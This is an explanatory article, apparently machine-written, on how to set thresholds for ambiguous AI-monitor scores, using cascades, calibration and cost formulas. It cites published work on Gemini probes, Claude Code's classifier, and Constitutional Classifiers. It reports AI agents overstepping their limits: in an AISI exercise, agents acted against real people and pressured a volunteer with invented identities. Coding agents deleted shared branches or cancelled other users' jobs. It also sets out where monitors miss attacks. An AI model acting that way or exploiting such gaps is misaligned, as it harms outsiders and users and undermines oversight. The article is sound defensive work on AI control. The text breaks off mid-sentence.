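# Handling the ambiguous middle band of AI monitor scores

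## What a monitor score says and why some scores settle nothing

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that scores how suspicious an AI system's inputs, actions or outputs are. AI companies use monitors against people who try to misuse a chatbot, for example to prepare a cyberattack. They also use monitors to watch AI agents, which are systems that run commands, edit files and use websites with little supervision. People cannot read all of this activity, so the score determines how most of it is handled.

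A common rule uses two thresholds. The system allows cases that score below the lower threshold and blocks cases that score above the upper one. The scores in between form the middle band, where the score alone is a poor reason to allow or block a case. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on requests for help with cyberattacks sent to one of Google's Gemini models. A monitor that uses little compute decided the cases at both ends, and a language model decided the rest. Such a chain of monitors is called a cascade, and escalation means passing a case to a check that takes more compute or a person's time.

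### What the monitor reads

The simplest monitor is a language model prompted to read a conversation and answer whether something in it looks harmful. With agents, the text matters less than the tool calls, the commands through which an agent acts on other software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier for the coding agent that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers remove the agent's own prose because a persuasive excuse could sway the classifier. They also remove whatever the tools return, because hostile instructions often arrive that way. The classifier therefore lacks some context, so if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, it cannot determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

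Other monitors bypass the words and work on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A small classifier that takes activations as its input is called a probe. In the simplest version, every token (a word or piece of a word) has a list of activations x, the probe multiplies this by a list of learned weights w, and it averages the results over all n tokens:

z = (1/n) · Σ (w · xⱼ) + b

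score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The constant b shifts the result up or down, and the second formula converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until known attacks score near 1 and known harmless requests near 0. One harmful sentence in a very long document barely changes the average, so the better probes that Kramár and colleagues built use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text instead. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. The researchers estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor.

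A company can combine all of these. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run on every token a model produces during training and testing with tools. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which review the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity.

### From a score to a decision

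Some monitors return only a yes-or-no verdict, including the prompted Gemini classifiers that Kramár and colleagues tested and the fast first stage of the Claude Code classifier. These verdicts have no middle band, so anyone who wants one needs a graded score.

What that score must be good at depends on its use. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on weaker models that monitor stronger ones, contains a prompt in which the monitor works under an audit budget of 1%: human auditors look at the most suspicious hundredth of cases and at no others. The prompt calls for calibrated scores and warns against giving everything a moderate one. Under a fixed budget of this kind, though, only the order of the scores matters. Halve every score and the auditors receive exactly the same cases. (A monitor that gives half its cases the same moderate score does real damage, because the auditors then have no order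 to follow.)

Setting a threshold by weighing the consequences of errors requires a calibrated score, not just one that ranks cases correctly. A calibrated score can be read as a probability, so one in ten cases scored 0.1 is harmful. A probe's output looks like a probability because it always lies between 0 and 1, but someone has to check that it matches the rate of harm in cases whose outcome is known.

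A check's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags or blocks. Its miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that it lets through. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but increases the miss rate. Someone reviewing a flagged case wants to know the chance that it is harmful, which neither rate measures.

### Why harmless and harmful cases get the same scores

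No single threshold separates harmful cases from harmless ones, because their scores overlap, most of all where harmless work resembles an attack. Kramár and colleagues measured this with hard negatives, which are harmless security requests such as a question about how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax exploited a software flaw. Used as a monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of the short hard negatives, and it missed 8.6% of the short attacks. The probe that the researchers selected for further experiments missed the same share of attacks, but wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of the hard negatives. Moving the threshold can't fix the overlap, because a threshold high enough to let the Equifax question through would also let more attacks through.

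Some of the overlap exists because the monitor is weak. One probe in the same study missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks in very long prompts. A security expert with time to read the long attacks should have recognized them, since the researchers had made them by placing harmful requests before, after or among large bodies of code. When the researchers trained a probe of the same design on long prompts as well, its miss rate on the long attacks fell to 1.3%, while false positives on long ordinary traffic rose from zero to about 1.2%. The long prompts therefore contained evidence that the earlier probe had failed to pick up. The job that Claude Code's classifier cannot trace is also at least partly due to a weak monitor, since the engineers chose, for good reasons, to withhold the record containing the missing information.

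Other cases stay unclear however good the monitor is, because they depend on what the user authorised. In one example from Anthropic's own incident log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The command's effect is clear, but even an expert with the complete transcript would have to guess whether the user meant the shared copies or only the ones on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which might have been a colleague's.

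Anthropic handles such cases by treating whatever the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This gives the classifier a rule to apply, though most of the misses Anthropic examined still came from misjudged consent. The rule does not reveal what the user intended, and it will sometimes stop an agent from doing exactly what the user wanted.

A single suspicion score combines two separate questions, how dangerous an action is and whether the user authorised it. A score of 0.5 could come from a mild action that nobody requested or from a drastic one that somebody probably did, and the two cases call for different handling. OpenAI separates these questions in its account of how it runs its coding agent Codex, where the reviewing model may approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one for which the user has given enough authorisation.

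Sometimes whether an action is misconduct depends almost entirely on whether it was permitted. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assigned agents to hack a simulated network, with open access to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs an agent went on to act against real people and organisations, in the worst case by inventing identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. Any expert would readily recognise that as misconduct. But a monitor that flagged all hacking would also have flagged the runs that went as planned. A useful monitor would have needed information about the limits of the exercise, and the instructions provided little. Nobody had told the agents to use their internet access only for the task or to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the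 rules.

A practical way to tell a weak monitor from an unclear case is to give the full record to several people who know the field. If they agree quickly, the monitor was weak, and a better one would probably have given a high or a low score. If they argue about what the user wanted, a better monitor with the same record will not help much, and the answer has to come from the user or from a rule.

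### Why a middle score rarely means even odds

The probability that a case with a mid-scale score is harmful depends on the base rate (the share of all cases that are harmful), so it can be far from 50%.

Take an invented company whose agents perform 100,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. The base rate is 0.02%. The company's monitor sorts the day's actions like this:

| Band | Actions | Harmful | Chance that an action is harmful |
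|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Middle | 1,900 | 9 | about 0.5% |
| Low | 98,000 | 3 | about 0.003% |

The last column gives the fraction of actions in each band that are harmful. In the middle band, that is 9 in 1,900, or about one in 211. Even in the high band, where the system blocks actions, 92 of every 100 are harmless.

This is a decent monitor. The middle band contains 9 of the 20 harmful actions (45%) and 1,891 of the 99,980 harmless ones (1.9%), so a harmful action is about 24 times as likely as a harmless one to get a middle score. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of harm before seeing the score by this ratio to give the odds afterward. A middle score therefore raises the odds from 20 to 99,980, or about 1 to 5,000, to about 1 to 210. That is a large increase, but the odds remain low because harmful actions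 are so rare. For a flag to mean even odds of harm, a monitor that caught all 20 harmful actions could flag only 20 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 0.02%.

Kramár and colleagues report no false positive rate that low on ordinary short prompts. At the same base rate of 20 attacks in 100,000 prompts, their selected probe would flag about 700 ordinary prompts and 18 real attacks, so only about one flag in forty would be correct. Because attacks are so rare, they weighted the error rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate on attacks when they chose their thresholds.

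Published figures on agents also suggest that serious trouble is uncommon, although they count alarms and refusals, and the true number of harmful actions is unknown. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, and none of the real alerts reached the highest level. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. All but 720 stayed within a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can touch. A separate reviewing agent examined those 720 and refused 7, or about 1%.

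The base rate also explains how a monitor's scores can be calibrated in testing but badly wrong in use. Suppose the invented company tests its monitor on a set of actions, half of which are harmful. The same 45% of harmful and 1.9% of harmless actions get a middle score, but now 96% of the actions in the middle band are harmful. If one action in ten were harmful, the figure would be 73%. If an engineer labelled the band "96% likely to be harmful" based on this test, the label would be too high by a factor of about 200 on real traffic. Correcting it is simple for someone who knows the real base rate, but usually nobody knows it well.

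Nearly half of the day's harmful actions, 9 in all, are in the middle band. Allowing the whole band would raise the number of harmful actions that get past the monitor from 3 to 12. Blocking it would stop those 9 but also block 1,891 harmless actions, about 210 for each harmful one. Neither option is attractive, so the company has reason to gather more information about these 1,900 cases in particular.

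### Before the action or after it

How much a further check can achieve depends on when it happens. Claude Code's classifier and OpenAI's reviewing agent both judge an action before it runs, so they can prevent it, but the agent being monitored has to wait. Delaying an action until a further check has finished is called a hold. Checking actions after they have run is called offline monitoring. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the usual form, in which monitors go through the transcripts of past actions and human reviewers examine what the monitors flag. Nobody has to wait, but a high score can only raise an alarm about an action that has already run.

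The delay varies a great deal. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system for training and testing flags something concerning. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and the teams on call cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity, so unresolved doubt counts against the agent in that case. At AISI, the unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July from unusual data leaving the network. The institute had no monitor built to watch the runs in real time.

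Besides adding delay, checking early gives the monitor less evidence. OpenAI, writing in July 2026 about models that work for long periods, argues that one must ask what a sequence of actions is working toward as well as whether each action is allowed. A check before the third step of twenty can consider only the first three steps. Some cases that warrant a middle score at that point would get a clear one by the end, when it may be too late to prevent the harm.

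There are four ways to respond to a middle score. The system can escalate the case to a stronger monitor, which reads more of the record or reasons about it for longer. It can let the agent go ahead in a restricted form, for instance on a copy of a database instead of the live one. It can sample again, getting a second score from the monitor or a second attempt from the agent. Or it can send the case to a person, who is slow and expensive but can ask the user what they meant. Once the action has run, it is too late to restrict it or replace it with a new attempt, and a stronger monitor or a person can only establish what happened and how much can still be undone.

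## Setting the lower and upper thresholds

The two thresholds should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how much effort it takes to check. The theory began with machines that read printed characters. Worn print and noise in the equipment made some characters ambiguous, and the machine could reject these instead of guessing. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, assigned a loss to each outcome in advance and derived the system with the lowest expected loss. Chow's rule, as it is now known, is that a classifier should decline to decide whenever its best guess has a higher expected loss than declining. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit this form of the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

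### Deriving the band from costs

For an AI monitor, declining to decide means sending the case for review. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful case through, B the cost of blocking a harmless one, and R the cost of a review, including the delay. Suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are:

allow: p · M

block: (1 − p) · B

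review: R

Allowing has a lower expected loss than reviewing when p is below R/M, and blocking does when p is above 1 − R/B. Reviewing has the lowest expected loss in between, so these two values are the lower and upper thresholds.

Suppose the invented company from the previous section estimates that a miss costs $10,000, a wrongful block $50 and a review $10. Its band then runs from 0.1% to 80%. Without reviewers, the company would block everything above a single threshold of B/(B + M), or about 0.5%. Because a review costs a fifth as much as a wrongful block, the company should review almost everything it would otherwise have blocked.

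In the company's table, about 0.5% of the 1,900 actions in the middle band were harmful. Reviewing them costs $19,000 a day, compared with $90,000 for allowing them all and $94,550 for blocking them all. Review is also cheaper for the 100 actions in the high band, 8% of which were harmful. Reviewing those costs $1,000 and blocking them costs $4,600, so with a reviewer this good, the company had set its upper threshold much too low.

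No band exists if R/M is at least 1 − R/B, which happens when R reaches MB/(M + B), or $49.75 here. Above that limit, the company should use the single threshold and review nothing. When a miss costs far more than a wrongful block, the limit is close to B, so a review has to cost less than the wrongful block it might prevent. If both errors cost the same, the limit is half the cost of an error, a condition that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) also uses.

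### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Now let the reviewer catch a share s of harmful cases and clear a share c of harmless ones. A review then costs R plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own errors:

review: R + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)(1 − c)B

Setting this equal to the cost of allowing gives the lower threshold, and setting it equal to the cost of blocking gives the upper one:

lower = (R + (1 − c)B) / (sM + (1 − c)B)

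upper = (cB − R) / (cB + (1 − s)M)

Doctors have used thresholds of this kind for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived one probability at which a doctor should start testing for a disease and a higher one at which the doctor should treat without testing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the formulas above, with R set to zero, for an imperfect tuberculosis test. The paper adds that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing even between the two thresholds, which is why the formulas above include R.

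With s = 0.5 and c = 0.95, the company's band shrinks from 0.1%–80% to about 0.25%–0.74%, mostly because the upper threshold falls. This reviewer clears 95% of harmless actions but also half of the harmful ones, so if an action has an 8% chance of being harmful, a clearance only lowers that chance to about 4.4%. That is still almost nine times the 0.5% above which blocking is better than allowing. The company should block the action even if the reviewer clears it, so it gains nothing from the review. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies the same reasoning to a rapid tuberculosis assay, arguing that a further test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the treatment threshold.

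The lower threshold rises because each review now prevents only half as much harm and adds a 5% risk of blocking harmless work.

In the running example, the company should now block the high band outright. Blocking it would cost $4,600, while reviewing it would cost about $41,000, nearly all of it from harmful actions that the reviewer cleared. The company should still send the middle band to the reviewer, but the margin is narrow. Review there costs about $69,000 including the reviewer's errors, which saves about $21,000 a day compared with allowing everything, down from $71,000 with the perfect reviewer.

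With a fallible reviewer, a band exists only if R is below (s + c − 1) · MB/(M + B), which is about $22 for this reviewer. Someone who ignored the case and guessed would have s + c = 1, so the limit would be zero and the review would not be worthwhile at any price. A company therefore needs to estimate s and c before it sets the band. It should use middle-band cases for this, because obvious cases would overstate the reviewer's accuracy.

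### Costs that differ by type of action

The costs in Chow's rule can vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection cost that varies this way, and M and B can too. Deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database should have different thresholds. In the table, B stays at $50 and R at $10, and only the cost of a miss changes.

| Cost of a miss | Single threshold, no review | Band, perfect reviewer | Band, s = 0.5 and c = 0.95 |
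|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 9.1% | 2% to 80% | 5.0% to 12.6% |
| $10,000 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 80% | 0.25% to 0.74% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.001% to 80% | 0.0025% to 0.0075% |

Only the lower threshold moves with a perfect reviewer, but both thresholds fall with the weaker one. A grave action with a 0.5% chance of being harmful is then blocked without review.

Clinicians shift their thresholds in the same direction. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians decided whether to test or treat invented patients who had HIV and possibly tuberculosis. For stable hospital patients, the treatment threshold was about 80%, and testing made sense between 8.2% and 97%. For unstable patients with suspected tuberculosis outside the brain, who might die without treatment, the treatment threshold was 3.4%, and testing made sense between 0.08% and 23%.

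A monitor for an AI agent therefore needs the type of action as well as the suspicion score. A company can keep a short list of action types, each with its own pair of thresholds. Those thresholds should also reflect how the cost of a wrongful block varies, since stopping an urgent security fix may cost far more than $50.

### When reviewers' time fixes the edges

If a company has 1,900 cases in its middle band and its reviewers can handle 800 a day, it has to narrow the band, whatever the formulas recommend. Chow considered this version of the problem, in which the designer fixes the rejection rate and minimises errors. Franc and colleagues proved that it leads to the same kind of rule as the version with costs. The company ranks cases by the expected cost of deciding them without review and sends the highest-ranked cases to the reviewers.

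That cost is the smaller of pM and (1 − p)B. In the running example, it peaks at nearly $50 for a case with a 0.5% chance of harm. It is $46 at 8% and $5 at either 0.05% or 90%. The company can apply the ranking by raising R in the formulas until the number of cases in the band fits the queue. If R has to rise to $40, the perfect reviewer's band narrows to 0.4%–20%. The company then allows cases below the narrower band and blocks those above it.

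The resulting R is worth recording. If the company has to set R at $40 when a review really costs $10, an extra reviewer would save more than they cost.

This order differs from the one under an audit budget, where people review the most suspicious cases first. Starting with the most suspicious cases is right for offline monitoring, where it is too late to block the action and the benefit of a review keeps growing with p, provided that the damage can still be limited. Before the action runs, the system can block the most suspicious cases automatically, so reviewers are often more useful on less suspicious ones.

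Limits on reviewers' time also change from hour to hour, so the fraud-review system in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) takes each analyst's capacity as an input when it assigns cases. It also estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a particular case correctly, instead of using one s and one c for the whole team. In tests with nine simulated analysts, it lowered the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average.

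If a company sets its thresholds to match its review capacity and traffic doubles overnight, it will allow some actions that it would have reviewed the day before, even though they are no less dangerous.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The formulas give thresholds as probabilities, but most monitors' scores do not behave like probabilities. Expected calibration error is a common measure of this mismatch. To compute it, researchers group a monitor's verdicts by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were right, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight.

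Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured this for nine guard models, language models trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The lowest average error was 14.4 percentage points on prompts and 11.4 on responses, and several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, found that newer guards have the same trouble with unfamiliar material. Every public guard they tested had an error above 30 points on at least one format that was new to it, such as a log of an agent's actions or a custom written policy. They reduced one small guard's average error by 35 points by training it on the same cases in several formats and penalising overconfidence more than underconfidence.

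Poorly calibrated scores often still rank cases in the right order. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct. On unfamiliar datasets, even the best-calibrated combination was off by about 20 points, but the estimates were still good at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones. Such scores are good enough for choosing which cases to review within a fixed audit budget, but not for setting thresholds calculated from costs.

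*TRACE* (2026), a paper on robots that follow a moving target, shows how large the mistake can be. The robot intervened when its risk score passed 0.868, which corresponded to an 11.2% risk of the bad outcome. The robot's behaviour was fine because the engineers had tuned the threshold by trying different values of the raw score. If someone had instead calculated, from how bad each kind of error would be, that the robot should intervene at an 87% risk and set the threshold to 0.87, it would have intervened at about an eighth of the intended risk.

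Several standard methods convert raw scores into probabilities, using cases whose outcome is known:

- Temperature scaling divides the score, before its conversion to a number between 0 and 1, by a single constant.
- Platt scaling fits two constants, one that stretches the score and one that shifts it.
- Isotonic regression fits any curve that never goes down, so it can correct stranger distortions but needs more data.

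*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared calibration methods on scores from language models acting as judges and found Platt scaling the most robust default. Isotonic regression overfitted the sample when the scores took only a few distinct values.

A score calibrated on a test set still needs correcting for the real base rate, by multiplying the odds:

real odds = test odds × (real base-rate odds / test base-rate odds)

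For the company's test set, which is half harmful, the real odds of harm are the test odds divided by 4,999. Multiplying the odds at each of the company's thresholds by 4,999 therefore converts them to the test scale. The perfect reviewer's band of 0.1%–80% becomes 83%–99.995%, and the weaker reviewer's band becomes roughly 93%–97%. An engineer who treated scores between 0.3 and 0.7 as "uncertain" would send reviewers no cases from either band.

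The base rate can also change after the company has set its thresholds. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied a system that handles some requests automatically and declines others. When the share of requests outside its scope rose to 30%, the precision of the old policy fell to 75%. Reweighting the data to match the new mix restored precision to 93.5%, but the system could then handle only 45.5% of requests. When the cases themselves had changed, and not just their mix, reweighting did not help and the system needed newly labelled cases.

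Fresh labels are hard to get at the lower threshold, because at a harm rate of 0.1% a reviewer must label about 10,000 cases to find ten harmful ones. Average calibration error covers the whole scale, so it is not very informative about this region. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) offers a more relevant measure, the share of cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. These cases will probably fall outside the middle band, so nobody will review them.

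### Choosing thresholds directly from errors

A company can avoid some of these difficulties by setting the thresholds without estimating probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an alternative, choosing the two thresholds that give the lowest total cost on labelled cases. Kramár and colleagues set the band for their cascade this way. They first tried a band centred on the probe's decision threshold, but judged it suboptimal and searched over pairs of thresholds instead.

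Such a search weights each type of error by how much it matters. To choose a single threshold for each probe, the Google DeepMind team minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic and 5 for misses. When comparing monitors, the team also gave a weight of 2 to false positives on hard negatives, which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. This weight did not affect the thresholds, because the data used to set them contained no hard negatives. The team chose these weights because attacks are rare and because it almost never wanted to flag an ordinary prompt but could accept occasionally flagging a harmless security question.

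These weights apply to rates, so one wrongful flag is not ten times as bad as one missed attack. At the invented base rate used above, 100,000 prompts include 20 attacks. One percentage point of false positives is then about 1,000 prompts. Under these weights, that is as bad as ten percentage points of misses, which is two attacks. Missing one attack at that base rate counts as much as wrongly flagging 500 ordinary prompts. The invented company's figures of $10,000 and $50 give misses less weight, at 200 to one.

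The researchers started with a weight of 1 and raised it to 5 after seeing extremely high miss rates, rather than deriving it from an estimate of harm. With a weight of 1, the probe they later selected missed 16.7% of short attacks and wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts and 2% of hard negatives. With a weight of 5, it missed 8.6% of short attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of hard negatives. Choosing between these results is easier than putting a number on the harm from a missed cyberattack, but it is still a judgement about M.

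### The objection that nobody knows M

Critics of cost-based thresholds doubt that anyone can specify the costs. Guan (2019), in *MOBA*, points out that these costs are hard to estimate, differ between the two kinds of error and change over time. Franc and colleagues add that the costs of an error and a rejection may be in different units. A company can reasonably estimate the cost of a cancelled computing job, but it has no past cases from which to estimate the cost of an AI agent helping to disable a power grid.

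Every lower threshold implies a value for M, even if nobody has stated one. A company that pays $10 for a reliable review and allows everything below 1% is acting as if a miss cost $1,000. If managers are sure that a miss would cost more than that for a particular type of action, they can tell that the threshold is too high for it without agreeing on the right figure.

Medical researchers have asked practitioners to state their thresholds directly. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians already weigh harms by intuition. For example, they may treat suspected malaria when it is not very likely, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. However, the thresholds physicians state can be much higher than calculated ones. For one form of tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues found that calculated treatment thresholds were around 2–3%, while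 most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm from a treatment they gave than about harm from a disease they left untreated. In one of the studies, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% that physicians gave. People who choose thresholds for AI monitors may also set them high, since users complain about blocked work and a missed attack may go unnoticed.

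A range for M is often enough. Suppose the company believes only that a miss costs between $10,000 and $1,000,000. With a perfect reviewer, the lower threshold is then between 0.1% and 0.001%. The middle band needs review at either extreme. Whether to review the 98,000 low-scoring actions depends on M, because their average chance of harm, about 0.003%, falls between the two possible thresholds. Reviewing all of them would cost $980,000 a day.

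For catastrophic harm, the objection is right, and p is as much of a problem as M. If 0.001% of cases are harmful, reviewers would have to label about a million to find ten. A company could set a maximum acceptable error rate instead of a cost. Franc and colleagues showed that this leads to the same form of rule, but the company would need the same unavailable data to check that it was meeting the limit. A low score is therefore too weak a reason to allow an action that could do catastrophic damage. Whatever the monitor's score, the company has to forbid that type of action, require explicit permission for it, or limit what the action can affect.

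## Passing uncertain cases to a stronger monitor

The reviewer in the previous section's formulas can be a language model instead of a person. A model that reads the whole record can check a case within seconds for a few cents, so it is usually the first thing to try on a middle band. How much it helps depends mainly on which cases reach it and on whether its mistakes differ from the cheaper monitor's.

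### Two kinds of cascade

When a cascade passes a case to the stronger monitor, the system uses that monitor's decision or a blend of the two monitors' scores. For all other cases, it uses the first monitor's decision.

Some cascades pass on only the middle band, so the weaker monitor allows low-scoring cases and blocks high-scoring ones by itself. Others pass on every case that scores above a single low threshold, so the weaker monitor can allow cases by itself but not block them.

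A middle-band cascade blocks every action in the high band, while a low-threshold cascade sends those actions to the second monitor as well. At the invented company, 92 of the 100 actions in the high band are harmless, and a low-threshold cascade could let most of them through by running 100 more checks. It might also let through some of the 8 harmful ones. Neither design catches a harmful action that scores below the lower threshold, because that action never reaches the second monitor.

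The running cost is easy to work out. If the cheap monitor costs c₁ per case, the costlier one c₂, and the rule passes on a share e of cases, then:

average cost per case = c₁ + e · c₂

### Consulting a language model on the middle band

The Gemini cascade that Kramár and colleagues built passes only the middle band of probe scores to a language model. To find good thresholds, they start with the language model classifying every case in a labelled set, then return cases to the probe from the two ends of the scale. Cases from the bottom are labelled "harmless" and cases from the top "attack". At each stage, they return cases from whichever end adds less error per language model call avoided. Sometimes this reduces the error, because the probe is right about a case the language model gets wrong. The resulting curve gives the lowest error for any number of calls.

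On the researchers' weighted error measure, which penalises false positives on ordinary traffic most, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. A cascade that consulted Flash on 8% of cases had a lower error than either. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. (With prompts of equal length, calling Flash on 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much. The lower figure must therefore come from a cascade that made fewer calls or escalated shorter prompts.)

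The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The error bars are wide, and most of them overlap. The researchers also drew the curve by trying different thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best point look better than it is. They think this matters little because they varied only one quantity.

Beyond the best point on the curve, sending more cases to Flash increased the error. Flash missed fewer attacks than the probe in multi-turn conversations (14% versus 26%) but more on very long prompts (6.1% versus 3.0%). Replacing the probe's verdict with Flash's when the probe is already confident can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

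A more capable model was not a better second stage either. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised fewer false alarms than Flash on harmless security questions, but it missed 16% of short attacks, almost twice as many as Flash. Cascades with Flash beat cascades with Pro at every level of cost, even though Pro's cost excluded its reasoning tokens. Someone choosing a second stage should test candidates on the cases it will handle and not assume that the most capable model will do best.

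### Sending on everything above a low threshold

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes low-threshold cascades at Anthropic. The classifiers look for conversations that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the first version, a small language model reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a second model, which costs roughly three times as much to run.

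The researchers set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from internal testing. They could accept many false alarms at this stage because each one only leads to another check. They set the second stage's threshold so that the second model, used alone, would flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

This cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier it replaced, and testers trying to defeat it found serious weaknesses at about the same rate. The updated second-stage model alone accounted for a threefold reduction in cost, and the cascade design accounted for the remaining factor of about two.

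The cost formula shows why the cascade did not save more. With c₁ at a third of c₂ and e at 10%, the average cost is 0.33c₂ + 0.10c₂. The first stage accounts for more than three quarters of that, so escalating fewer cases would barely reduce it.

The researchers therefore replaced the first stage with a probe, which uses almost no extra compute. The later system escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives 0.055c₂, about an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the reduction they report. For a month they ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it act, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The original 2025 system had refused 0.38%, while the first cascade's rate was slightly lower than the new system's, at 0.036%. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the probe-based version and found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts, the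 lowest rate of any version.

In this later system the second stage does not have the last word. The final score is a blend of the two monitors' raw scores, before conversion to a number between 0 and 1:

final = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

If the probe gives a case +3 (strongly harmful) and the classifier gives it −2 (probably harmless), the blend is +0.75. The classifier lowers the score substantially but doesn't cancel the probe's evidence.

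### Why a second stage that only clears flags adds misses

Claude Code's classifier gives its second stage full power to clear. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons at length before deciding. Anthropic published the error rates with and without the second stage:

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
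|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The rise in misses follows from the design. The second stage sees only what the first has flagged, so it can't recover anything that the first stage let through. It can only agree with a flag or remove it. Let m be the first stage's miss rate and q the share of correctly flagged harmful cases that the second stage wrongly clears. Then:

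total miss rate = m + (1 − m) · q

This can never be lower than m, and it equals m only if the second stage makes no mistakes on harmful cases. For the 52 real actions, q is about 11%, and for the synthetic ones it is about 4%. In the same step, the second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms.

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. However, the design guarantees the direction of the change.

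The second stage is worth using if the wrongful blocks it prevents would cost more than the extra harmful actions it lets through. Suppose the invented company ran this classifier on its 100,000 daily actions, 20 of them harmful. The second stage would prevent about 8,100 wrongful blocks, saving $405,000 at $50 each. It would also let through about two more harmful actions, costing $20,800 at $10,000 each. It is plainly worth having for ordinary actions. But for types of action where a miss costs more than about $195,000, the company would do better to turn the second stage off and block everything the fast filter flags.

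Anthropic has since done something similar. It now treats sending code or secrets outside the organisation as a "hard deny", which the classifier should never approve, whatever the user seems to have said.

In most of the misses, the classifier identified the danger, such as a command that would overwrite shared history, but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. In one case, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which does not mention overwriting anything. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to correct this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

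Longer reasoning may encourage this error. A model that reasons step by step can find something that looks like the user's approval and stop checking, while the fast filter doesn't reason long enough to argue that the user consented. Anthropic does not test this explanation, but it fits the pattern of the misses.

### The running example with a second stage

Suppose the company sends its 1,900 middle-band actions to a stronger monitor that keeps 8 of the 9 harmful ones and about 95 (5%) of the 1,891 harmless ones. That leaves about 103 cases. In the previous section's terms, this monitor has s = 0.89 and c = 0.95, almost exactly what Claude Code's second stage achieved on real cases.

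The stronger monitor clears 1,797 actions, one of which is harmful. A chance of about 0.06% is too low to justify paying even a perfect human reviewer $10 a case, so the company should allow these actions. The chance of harm among the remaining 103 has risen from 0.5% to 7.8%.

What to do with those 103 depends on the people available:

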